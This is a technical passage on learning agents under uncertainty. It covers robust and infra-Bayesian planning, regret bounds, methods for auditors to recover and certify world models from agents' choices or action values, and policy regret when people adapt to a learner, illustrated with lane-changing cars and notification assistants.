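A learner that notices a change and refits its model still relies on one model, and other drivers can make the new one wrong too. It can instead keep several partial models of the world, assume only that at least one is true, and plan for the worst case that each allows.

### Planning against a range

The simplest version of this idea is the robust Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, such as the notification example, has one transition function. A robust one has a whole set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions over the next state, and the planner assumes that an adversary picks the least favourable. If the adversary's choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

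$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\left[\, r + \gamma V(s') \,\right].$$

Suppose a car wants to change lanes. Merging at once gives a reward of 1 if the driver in the next lane makes room and 0 otherwise. Waiting for a gap gives a certain reward of 0.5. The engineers know only that the driver makes room with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. An agent that averages takes the midpoint, 0.6, and merges because 0.6 is more than 0.5. A worst-case planner compares 0.3 with 0.5 and waits.

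Over 1,000 lane changes, waiting earns 500, and merging earns between 300 and 900 on average. These limits hold even if drivers learn from what the car does, as long as the probability stays within the range. That condition doesn't guarantee the averaging agent's forecast of 600.

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out that a robust Markov decision process is equivalent to a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. One player chooses the actions and the other chooses from the sets, much as in the game that produces a shield. Appel and Kosoy also note that most research on learning in this setting places each set around a central model, typically a simulator, and trains the agent in that model. This approach only helps if an accurate simulator is available.

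A planner with a fixed range also never becomes less cautious when drivers turn out to be cooperative, so the car keeps waiting even if they make room 90% of the time.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent learn which of several partial descriptions of the world holds. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (writing as Diffractor) presented it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy argued that a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is computationally simple, because it can only work with simple hypotheses. A world that contains the agent and others like it is not that simple, so it is not among the agent's hypotheses.

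One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit in a sequence is 0. An ordinary probability distribution must also assign probabilities to the odd-numbered bits, and these may be inaccurate. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which the even-numbered bits are 0, so the odd-numbered bits can follow any rule, even one that no computer could calculate. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of distributions in the set is also in it.

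The agent evaluates a reward function $f$ under such a set $\Psi$ by its lower expectation, the worst average that the set allows:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} \mathbb{E}_\mu[f].$$

The car can also give each hypothesis a prior weight and average the lower expectations. Suppose it gives 80% weight to the hypothesis that drivers make room with probability 0.7 to 0.9, and 20% to the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3 to 0.9. Merging is then worth $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.62$, so the car merges. It assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, but doesn't assume that the worst hypothesis is true.

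### Why the update keeps an offset

An agent that plans for the worst case often hedges, but it can lose its reason to hedge if it updates its beliefs in the usual way. Appel and Kosoy's introduction illustrates this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

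After tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. What it should say after heads is less obvious. For an agent that doesn't randomize, the expected rewards before the toss are:

| Plan for heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each environment separately and considers only what can still happen. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan, even though the plan already allowed for heads.

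The calculation leaves out what the agent would have earned after tails. That contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Infra-Bayesianism keeps these amounts by replacing each distribution with an affine measure $(\lambda\mu, b)$, whose value is $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. The number $\lambda$ is a scale, and $b$ is the affine offset. When the agent observes an event $L$, the update is

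$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu\,\mathbf 1_L,\;\; b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-\mathbf 1_L) f]\big),$$

where $\mathbf 1_L$ is 1 if $L$ happened and 0 otherwise. The part of the distribution that agrees with the observation stays, and the expected reward from the rest moves into the offset.

After heads, half the probability remains in each environment, and the offsets are 0.5 and 0.25. Saying "heads" is worth $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 = 1$ in COPY and $0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 = 0.25$ in REVERSE HEADS, as in the table. The values for "tails" also match, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling applies equally to all options, so it does not change their order. If the set contains only one distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

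This consistency matters for verification because engineers who calculate a plan's worst-case value before deployment need the agent to keep following that plan after it makes new observations.

### What the regret bound promises

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, proved regret bounds for problems in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, each with an unknown set of outcome distributions. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory and improved the bounds. In their framework, a partial model $M$ assigns to each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes. Its guaranteed value is the best worst case,

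$$v(M) = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r].$$

The model is true if the actual distribution lies in the set in every round, whatever happened before. The regret against $M$ over $T$ rounds is the largest possible value of

$$T\, v(M) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]$$

in any environment for which $M$ is true. If this grows more slowly than $T$ for every model in the class, the learner's average reward eventually comes close to, or exceeds, the highest guaranteed value of any true model.

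Suppose the car starts with the two models, which put the probability that other drivers make room at 0.7 to 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.9. If the probability never drops below 0.7, both models are true and the car must eventually earn nearly 0.7 per lane change. If it sometimes drops to 0.4, only the model with the wider range is true, and the guarantee falls to the 0.5 the car can earn by waiting. If it drops to 0.2, neither model is true and the theorem guarantees nothing.

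The drivers may change within a range for any reason, including in response to the car. The benchmark $v(M)$ accounts for this, because the best action would have earned at least that much however they reacted. But $v(M)$ is only a lower limit, so the bound doesn't include the reward lost if drivers would have become friendlier towards a car with different habits.

The car doesn't need a model for a choice this small. Each action earns on average at least its worst-case value in every round. EXP3 does nearly as well as the best fixed action without using any hypotheses, so it also earns nearly $v(M)$. Its guarantee holds even if the drivers' probability drops to 0.2.

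Models become useful when the agent must choose among whole policies. With 10 steps per episode, 10 states and 2 actions, there are $2^{100}$ policies that assign an action to each step and state. EXP3's bound grows with the square root of that number if it treats each policy as an option. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Appel and Kosoy obtain a regret of about

$$H\sqrt{S^3 A\, T},$$

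leaving out constants and logarithms. In the example this is $447\sqrt T$. With rewards scaled so that the guaranteed total per episode is at most 1, the average shortfall falls to 0.1 after about 20 million episodes. That is still a lot of data, but it does not grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Regret against the best policy in hindsight would grow exponentially in some of these problems, which is why they use the guaranteed value as the benchmark.

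The algorithm makes forecasts with a simulated prediction market. Each partial model has a bettor that bets against the market when the market's forecast lies outside the model's set. If a model is true and the forecasts stay far from its set, its bettor keeps winning. But the market's total wealth is constant, so the bettor can't keep winning for long. With 1,000 models and a failure probability of 5%, the total distance between the forecasts and any true model is at most $\ln 40{,}000 \approx 10.6$, however long the algorithm runs. A single round can add at most 1 to this total.

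A forecast can also fall within a true model's set and still overestimate the reward. If the model specifies only that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8, a forecast of 0.9 doesn't contradict the model. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market's reward forecasts are too high.

The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is not known whether an efficient one can match its dependence on $T$. Every episode also begins from the same initial state, so an irreversible mistake affects at most one episode, whereas a real car cannot start over after a crash.

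### A working agent in 2026

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a proof of concept for stateless problems, in which actions do not affect later situations. The program stores only the corner points of each set of affine measures, because the worst case always lies at one of them. When they gave it a single measure as a check, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four bandit problems.

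Aryal and colleagues then tested agents on a two-armed bandit whose reward probabilities can change at every step. The first arm's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 and loses at most 0.3 per step compared with the better arm. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can lose 0.5 per step. But this comparison depends on the prior, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

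Another experiment does involve learning. One arm pays with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world, whereas each Bayesian agent started with one. The table shows results for the agents that always take the action with the highest estimated value:

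| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

So the infra-Bayesian agent did as well in mostly risky worlds as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But the prior had to be badly wrong for this advantage to appear. Each pull of the trapped arm reduced reward by 9.6 on average, while in a safe world the better arm yielded only 0.4 more than the other. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm yields more should therefore avoid that arm once the probability of a risky world exceeds 4%. A prior of 5% would have been enough to make it do so, even though the true share of risky worlds was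 99%.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which another party predicts the agent's policy. An open box contains \$1. A closed box contains \$10 if the predictor expects the agent to take only the closed box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking only the closed box earns $10\alpha$ on average, and taking both earns $10(1-\alpha) + 1$. Taking only the closed box is better when $\alpha$ exceeds 0.55, and the agent consistently chose the better policy. An agent that treats the contents of the closed box as fixed takes both boxes and does worse against a good predictor. The problem matters outside philosophy because human drivers who anticipate a car's driving style are also predictors.

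However, the experiment is weak evidence for infra-Bayesianism. The program already contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so there was nothing to learn, and any planner that used the same formula to compare policies would have reached the same answer.

The theory is also meant to handle problems in which a predictor foresees the agent's policy. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, a hypothesis can let the predictor make any prediction and treat a false prediction as impossible. The prediction is then always right in the worst case, so the agent plans as if the predictor will foresee its policy. This fails when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers versions in which an agent meets such problems repeatedly and has to learn.

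A model for controlling a car or a robot also needs states, because what the machine does now changes what it can do later. Aryal and colleagues' program has no states and handles only small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. Its regret still grows linearly with time. Appel and Kosoy's theory covers episodes with many steps but lacks an efficient algorithm, so neither provides a practical agent for sequential environments.

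### The hot stove

Partial hypotheses prevent one of the earlier failures, in which the learner plays the worse action Y as long as the observations alternate between 0 and 1. If one hypothesis allows any sequence of observations, an adversary would choose the alternating one, and the learner's regret under that hypothesis would be large. A low-regret learner therefore cannot behave this way.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (Matolcsi, 2023) shows that the repair fails when the loss also depends on the observations. Suppose playing Y adds 1 to the loss and every observed 1 adds 10. An adversary that can choose freely would show only 1s, for a loss of 10 per step. The alternating sequence gives the agent an average loss of 5 per step, plus 1 for the mistake. The adversary gains nothing by exploiting the habit, so the learner can have it and still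 have low regret.

More detailed hypotheses help. In the earlier sequence with 0s at the multiples of 4, 9 and larger squares, about 61% of the entries are 1s. A simple partial hypothesis that requires a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and allows anything elsewhere captures much of this pattern. Under this hypothesis, an adversary that shows 1s wherever it can inflicts a loss of 6.67 per step. If the agent plays Y whenever it sees the original sequence, the adversary can produce that sequence and inflict 6.08 plus 1, or 7.08. The adversary now does more damage by exploiting the habit, so an agent with low regret under this hypothesis can't have it. Matolcsi considers the approach promising but doubts that anyone can find a class of hypotheses detailed enough for the real world and small enough for an agent to use.

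In one illustration of the difficulty, an agent has learned that a hot stove always burns its hand, and it expects the worst of everything it has no model of. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, so it no longer has a reason to avoid touching the stove.

Suppose an agent loses 1 a day if it burns its hand and could lose up to 10 a day from everything else. The guarantee limits its total loss to about 10 a day. If it in fact loses only 5 from everything else, it can burn its hand every day, lose 6 a day, and stay within the limit. The guarantee therefore allows mistakes the agent already knew how to avoid when the world turns out better than the worst case.

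One possible remedy is to add hypotheses that limit how bad the unmodelled part of the world is on average. Matolcsi objects that someone has to choose the period for the average. A rule such as "at least 35 good observations in every 100" fails when good and bad spells keep getting longer. A limit on the average over the agent's whole life can be impossible to test in time. For example, to find out whether stoves will stop burning it halfway through its life, an agent would have to keep touching them until then.

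Kosoy replied that an agent that touches the stove is exploring by testing hypotheses under which touching it is sometimes good, as any agent that learns must do. Early chemists may have looked foolish for similar reasons. Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story had finished exploring and already knew that the stove burns, so it is odd for a change in the weather to remove the guarantee.

Kosoy then conceded that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but argued that a natural algorithm wouldn't do it. Such an algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the observations and follows the best policy for it, so it touches the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommends doing so. Kosoy also proposed a stricter requirement, that the agent converge to a policy that remains optimal when the true hypothesis includes a little noise, but withdrew it in the same exchange because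 several hypotheses can be true at once and recommend different policies.

Kosoy's defence of natural algorithms is plausible, but it is about which algorithms people would build. The theorem covers every algorithm with low regret, including ones that touch the stove, so Matolcsi's criticism of what researchers can currently prove still holds.

### The cost of caution and the choice of the set

The worst-case planner in the lane-change example gives up 0.4 in reward per lane change if drivers make room 90% of the time. Merging gives up at most 0.2, when drivers make room 30% of the time. A planner that minimized the largest possible regret instead of maximizing the smallest possible reward would therefore merge. Both rules guard against a worst case, so the designer has to decide whether to limit the largest regret or protect the smallest reward.

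The waiting car also has zero regret against the range from 0.3 to 0.9, since it earns exactly the guaranteed value of 0.5. To make the learner take advantage of friendly drivers, the designer has to add narrower hypotheses, such as the range from 0.7 to 0.9. The bound then requires the learner to earn more whenever one of them is true.

In the trap experiment's mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was about 39 higher than the Bayesian's. In mostly risky worlds, it was 600 lower than that of the Bayesian with the wrong prior. Judging by these medians alone, the infra-Bayesian agent is the better choice if the chance of facing a mostly risky world with that wrong prior exceeds about 6%. A designer who compares the agents this way needs to estimate that chance, although the infra-Bayesian agent was meant to work without such estimates. The decision is easier when the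 possible harm is so bad that almost any amount of extra regret in safe worlds is acceptable.

Someone also has to choose the sets. Aryal and colleagues specified them by hand in their experiments. Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, argue that designers can infer them from several training datasets. For example, an engineer could record how often drivers make room in ten cities and use the range that covers all ten. That range would capture how drivers differ today, but not how they will behave after a year among cars that always wait, because no city has such cars yet.

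Ranges of probabilities are also harder to monitor than the 15-metre minimum distance in the earlier example. One driver who leaves only 10 metres shows that the distance assumption is false, whereas any probability below 1 allows for a driver who doesn't make room. If drivers make room 25% of the time, the car needs more than 200 lane changes for good evidence, at the 95% level, that the probability has dropped below 0.3, and the drivers may have changed again by then.

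The choice of range can decide what the car does. Waiting is the better worst-case action as long as the lower end is below 0.5. An engineer who wants the car to merge can raise that end from 0.3 to 0.51 without making any error in the later calculations, so a reviewer has to ask what evidence supports the new number.

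## Do capable model-free agents contain a world model that can be inspected?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent reliably reaches sufficiently complex goals, its choices alone determine an approximate transition model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. Engineers could therefore train an agent without supplying a world model or building the agent to learn one, then recover a model for inspection.

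### Recovering a probability from an agent's choices

The theorem is about agents that take goals as instructions. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences. A sub-goal might be to reach a certain state eventually or at the next step. A goal's depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal up to depth $n$ is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

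Suppose a car can signal that it wants to merge, and the driver in the next lane either makes room or doesn't. The true probability of making room is 0.7. An auditor who doesn't know this, and can't see inside the car's software, gives the car a goal that it can meet in two ways:

- Flash the headlights now, then signal ten times and get room at most $k$ times.
- Sound the horn now, then signal ten times and get room more than $k$ times.

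The headlights and the horn serve only to show which option the car has chosen. The auditor asks about $k = 0$, then $k = 1$, and so on. Around the middle, the chances of success are:

| $k$ | Room at most $k$ times | Room more than $k$ times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal car sounds the horn up to $k = 6$ and flashes its headlights from $k = 7$. The auditor divides 7 by the number of attempts, ten, and gets 0.7. The auditor needs to see only the car's first action for each $k$, so the car never has to make the ten attempts. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition model.

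A less competent car blurs the switching point. With a failure rate of 50%, it may choose the less likely option whenever that option is at least half as likely as the other. This is the case at $k = 6$ and $k = 7$ but not at 5 or 8, so the switch can come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. In general, for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, Richens and colleagues proved that

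$$|\hat p - p| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}\;.$$

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, so the bound here is 0.205, about twice the largest error that can occur. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would require goals with 2,100 attempts for an optimal car and 21,000 for a car with a failure rate of 90%. Deep enough goals can therefore make up for any failure rate below 100%.

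This method can miss rare events. If an action causes a crash once in 10,000 times, for example, then no crash is more likely than at least one until a goal involves about 6,900 attempts. Below that number, an optimal agent chooses exactly as it would if crashes were impossible, so the auditor recovers a crash probability of zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent need not learn low-probability transitions, but many accidents are transitions of this kind.

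An experiment tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell to 0.031 with the deepest goals. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the recovery still worked on average. The test shows that an auditor can recover a model from the policy alone. Because these agents planned with a learned model, it does not show that model-free training produces agents competent enough for this to work.

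### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other (a "communicating" environment), which rules out crashes from which the car can't recover. The fixed probabilities rule out drivers who change their habits.

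The agent must also accept many goals. LinkedIn's notification assistant has a single built-in reward, so an auditor cannot offer it a choice between two goals.

Agents that look only one step ahead are another exception. A health app that sends whichever message is most likely to help now will send message A rather than message B whether they work 60% and 50% of the time or 6% and 5%. Richens and colleagues proved that even a policy that is optimal for every one-step goal can't be used to bound any single transition probability.

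*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes two of the assumptions. It extends the result to agents that randomize, provided that their failure rate is below 50%. At 50%, an agent could qualify by tossing a coin for its first action every time, and nothing could be learned from its choices. Allowing randomness raises the error bound moderately. In the merging example, with 2,100 attempts and a failure rate of 10%, the bound rises from 0.0105 to 0.0135.

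Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough for deterministic agents. The auditor can ask the car to choose between getting room several times in a row and being refused several times in a row. When $p$ is 0.7, three successes in a row have a probability of 34%, one refusal 30%, and four successes 24%. An optimal car therefore prefers three successes to one refusal, and one refusal to four successes. These two choices show that $p$ lies between 0.68 and 0.72.

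The extension to partial observability is weaker than it sounds. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. There is also no time limit, so the agent only needs to know which option has the better odds when it chooses its first action. After that, it can do as well as possible by moving at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing anything about the environment. The reliance on true states limits the result when the environment includes people, because their intentions are part of the true state but a tester can't observe them.

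### Working backwards from action values

An auditor who can see the agent's action values has more to work with. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from the Bellman equation for each goal $g$:

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\, r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s') \,\big],$$

where $V_g(s')$ is the value of the next state under the agent's policy. Q-learning takes the environment as given and adjusts the action values until the equation holds. Their method, P-learning, takes the action values, policy and rewards as given and adjusts a candidate transition model $P$ instead.

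If getting room is worth 10 to the car, being refused is worth 0, and the action value of signalling is 7, then the probability of getting room must be 0.7. If there is a third possible outcome, in which the other driver speeds up, one equation is not enough, and the auditor also needs the action values for a second goal that values the outcomes differently. In a finite environment with random transitions, the auditor generally needs as many goals as there are states. If transitions are deterministic, almost any single reward function is enough, because the auditor only has to find the next state whose value is consistent with the action value.

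With too few goals, many models fit equally well, and the one P-learning finds depends on its starting guess, so part of the recovered model reflects the auditor's assumption. Errors in the action values also cause errors in the recovered model, and these are larger when the outcomes have similar values. An error of 0.1 in the value of signalling shifts the estimated probability by 0.01 if the two outcomes are worth 10 and 0, but by 0.1 if they are worth 10 and 9.

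Letcher and colleagues tested the method on model-free agents. In FourRooms, a small grid world, one goal was enough to recover the world model almost perfectly when each move always had the same result. Four were enough when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with two joints, the agent trained on only four goals, each a position for its fingertip. Its action values were rather inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, where 0 is perfect, but the recovered model's error was only 0.00012.

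The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the recovered Reacher model. These were nearly optimal even for reaching a given speed, a kind of goal the original agent had never trained on. An auditor could use the same technique to find out what an agent's knowledge would allow it to do if given a different goal.

In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, one agent trained on positions and another on velocities. The world models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. Agreement between two agents' models is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

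P-learning has not been shown to work in very large environments, and it doesn't cover partial observability or agents that learn a policy without action values. For continuous environments with random transitions, the proofs cover only agents that follow the same policy for every goal. LinkedIn's assistant has action values for only one reward, and people respond to messages unpredictably. Letcher and colleagues proved that in some environments no single reward is enough to identify the transitions, even if the auditor has the values for every policy and discount factor.

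### Certifying one transition at a time

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) objects to the original theorem because no realistic agent has the same failure rate on all goals. If an agent is suboptimal and acts only on its current state and goal, then for any limit below 100%, its failure rate will exceed that limit on some sufficiently deep goal. But Richens and colleagues' proof needs only a small set of goals, and Lu and colleagues take this further by certifying each transition separately.

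Their auditor asks the car to choose between getting room exactly $r$ times and exactly $r+1$ times in $n$ attempts. Each choice narrows the range of probabilities at which the car's failure rate could be as low as $\delta$. If the true probability lies within the final range, the auditor certifies the transition. The error of the recovered estimate is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,p(1-p).$$

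With 100 attempts, a failure rate of 1% and $p = 0.7$, this is 0.007. With a failure rate of 10%, it is 0.032, and more attempts can't bring it below 0.026 because the second term doesn't depend on $n$. The bound therefore improves on the original only for small failure rates and moderate depths.

Lu and colleagues tried the method in a grid world with 20 states and a maze with 625, again with agents that planned using a learned model. In the maze, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When its task was to write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

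However, the auditor must already know the true probability or have a trusted estimate of it from a simulator or logs. A certificate therefore confirms that the agent has learned something its auditors knew beforehand. This is useful for a few critical steps that engineers can measure, such as braking on a wet road, but it doesn't give them a model of anything they could not model themselves.

Without such an outside check, the auditor can badly misjudge the agent. Lu and colleagues proved that if an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can always construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. A car that never merges among friendly drivers may be planning badly, or planning well on the false belief that drivers are hostile.

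### Does the choice between the two approaches disappear?

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This weakens one argument for model-free learning, that it avoids the errors of a wrong model. If a model-free car's choices imply that drivers make room 70% of the time when the true figure is 40%, the car will make much the same mistakes as a planner whose model contains that error.

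But the theorem shows only what information the policy contains, not that the agent plans with it. Engineers still have to decide how to train the agent. If they build it around a world model, they can examine the model and reject it before the agent acts. To recover a model from a model-free agent, they need an agent that is already capable, and they have to test it to establish its failure rate.

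A verifier of the kind used in guaranteed safe AI could in principle use a recovered model. But guaranteeing a one-step error of 0.01 required goals with 2,100 attempts, and even that error limits planning to about 11 steps ahead under the earlier worst-case calculation.

Richens and colleagues also note that if an agent acts nearly optimally by its own beliefs, the recovery procedure returns those beliefs, whether or not they are true. In their experiment, the average error for agents with only 500 steps of experience was 0.157 at a goal depth of 50 and still 0.155 at a depth of 600. Deeper goals hardly helped, presumably because the auditor had already recovered what the agents believed, and their beliefs were wrong.

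The recovered model can also stop matching the world when other people change. Suppose drivers used to make room 70% of the time but now do so only 40% of the time, and the car's policy is frozen. The car still switches from the horn to the headlights at seven out of ten, so the auditor still recovers 0.7. That estimate still predicts the car's choices, but it is now wrong about the traffic. The auditor could usually detect the mismatch from about 30 lane changes, and would then know which of the car's assumptions is out of date.

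If the car keeps adapting, the recovered model can change too. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face one of several environments without being told which. Suppose the same traffic situation requires different actions in two cities because their drivers behave differently. The paper proves that an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both cities must have different information in its memory in each city when it reaches that situation. If the memory is also good enough to predict the results of certain one-step test goals, an auditor can decode the local transition probabilities from it. The auditor would have to read the memory again after the car moved to another city. The proof assumes that the environment stays the same throughout an episode, so it doesn't cover drivers who change partway through.

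### Predicting the agent in a changed environment

A recovered transition model helps predict how an agent will pursue new goals, but predicting what it will do in a new environment also requires causal knowledge, as in the earlier example of poor visibility and collisions.

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much an observer can infer in such cases. They favoured the observer by assuming that the agent maximizes a known utility and that its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment.

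In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure is good in 40% of patients and poor in the rest. Among patients with good blood pressure, treatment 0 works for half and treatment 1 works for all. Among patients with poor blood pressure, each treatment works for a third. Doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The data don't show how the 60% with poor blood pressure would have responded to either treatment if their blood pressure had been good.

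Two world models fit the original data perfectly and differ only in how well each treatment now works. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the second, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, although both had behaved identically before.

Bellot and colleagues derived the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision when the change is known. In this example, the observer has to assume the worst for every patient whose blood pressure used to be poor, meaning that treatment 1 fails and treatment 0 works. If a share $q$ of patients had good blood pressure originally, treatment 1 then leads by

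$$q - \left(\tfrac{q}{2} + 1 - q\right) = \tfrac{3}{2}q - 1 .$$

With $q$ at 40%, this is −0.4, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. If $q$ were above two thirds, the AI would be certain to choose treatment 1. Past behaviour is therefore a better guide when the new conditions were already common.

If the agent learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much of the agent's past behaviour is on record. A frozen policy that doesn't take the change into account is easier to predict because it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, but those outputs may still be unsafe.

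Observers can narrow the possibilities by watching the agent in several environments or by collecting data on the new population. Bellot and colleagues see their results as support for designing and inferring world models. An auditor who can examine the agent's internals, or ask it what it would do in a new situation, also has more evidence than past behaviour alone. But the auditor has to describe the situation in order to ask about it, which is difficult while other drivers are still learning how to respond to the car.

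## What changes when the other agents adapt to the learner?

Drivers who meet a cautious self-driving car every day learn to behave differently from drivers who meet a pushy one, so the car's current policy partly determines how drivers will treat it next year. To judge that policy, engineers need to know how the drivers would have behaved if the car had followed another policy from the start. External regret, which multiplicative weights and EXP3 keep small, doesn't account for this because it holds the drivers' observed behaviour fixed.

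### Zero external regret with a worse result

Suppose the notification assistant sends one message a day and chooses its style. A plain notification is worth 0.8 times the person's current responsiveness, which starts at 1. An attention-grabbing one is worth 1.0 times the current responsiveness, but it lowers all later responsiveness by 1%. Over 100 days, an assistant that always sends the grabbing kind earns

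$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^{99} \approx 63.4 ,$$

while one that always sends the plain kind earns 80.

External regret ranks the two assistants in the wrong order because it compares each choice with its alternatives at the responsiveness the person actually had that day. For the assistant that always grabs, a plain message would have earned 20% less every day, or 50.7 in total, so its external regret is zero. For the assistant that always sends plain messages, responsiveness stays at 1 and a grabbing message would have earned 0.2 more every day, so its external regret is 20.

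The same thing happens to any assistant with low external regret. Let $P$ be the person's total responsiveness on the days with plain messages. Grabbing messages would have earned $0.2P$ more on those days, so the external regret $R$ is at least $0.2P$. Plain messages earn $0.8P$, and grabbing messages earn at most $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$ in total, so the total reward is at most $0.8P + 100 \le 4R + 100$. Over 1,000 days with two options, multiplicative weights keeps the expected external regret below 19, so an assistant using it earns at most about 175 on average, while always sending plain messages earns 800.

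A short test would not reveal the problem. Over 33 days, the length of Twitter's test, always grabbing earns 28.2 and always sending plain messages earns 26.4. Plain messages don't earn more in total until day 48.

### Policy regret

In Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, the proposed remedy is a different benchmark. Let $u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)$ be the reward at step $t$, which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. External regret is

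$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_1,\dots,a_{t-1},a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t),$$

and policy regret is

$$\max_a \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a,\dots,a) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^T u_t(a_1,\dots,a_t).$$

The two definitions differ only in the first sum. For external regret, it is calculated as if the learner played $a$ today after its real history and the opponent didn't notice the switch. For policy regret, it is calculated as if the learner had played $a$ all along and the opponent had reacted to that. For the assistant that always grabs, policy regret is $80 - 63.4 = 16.6$.

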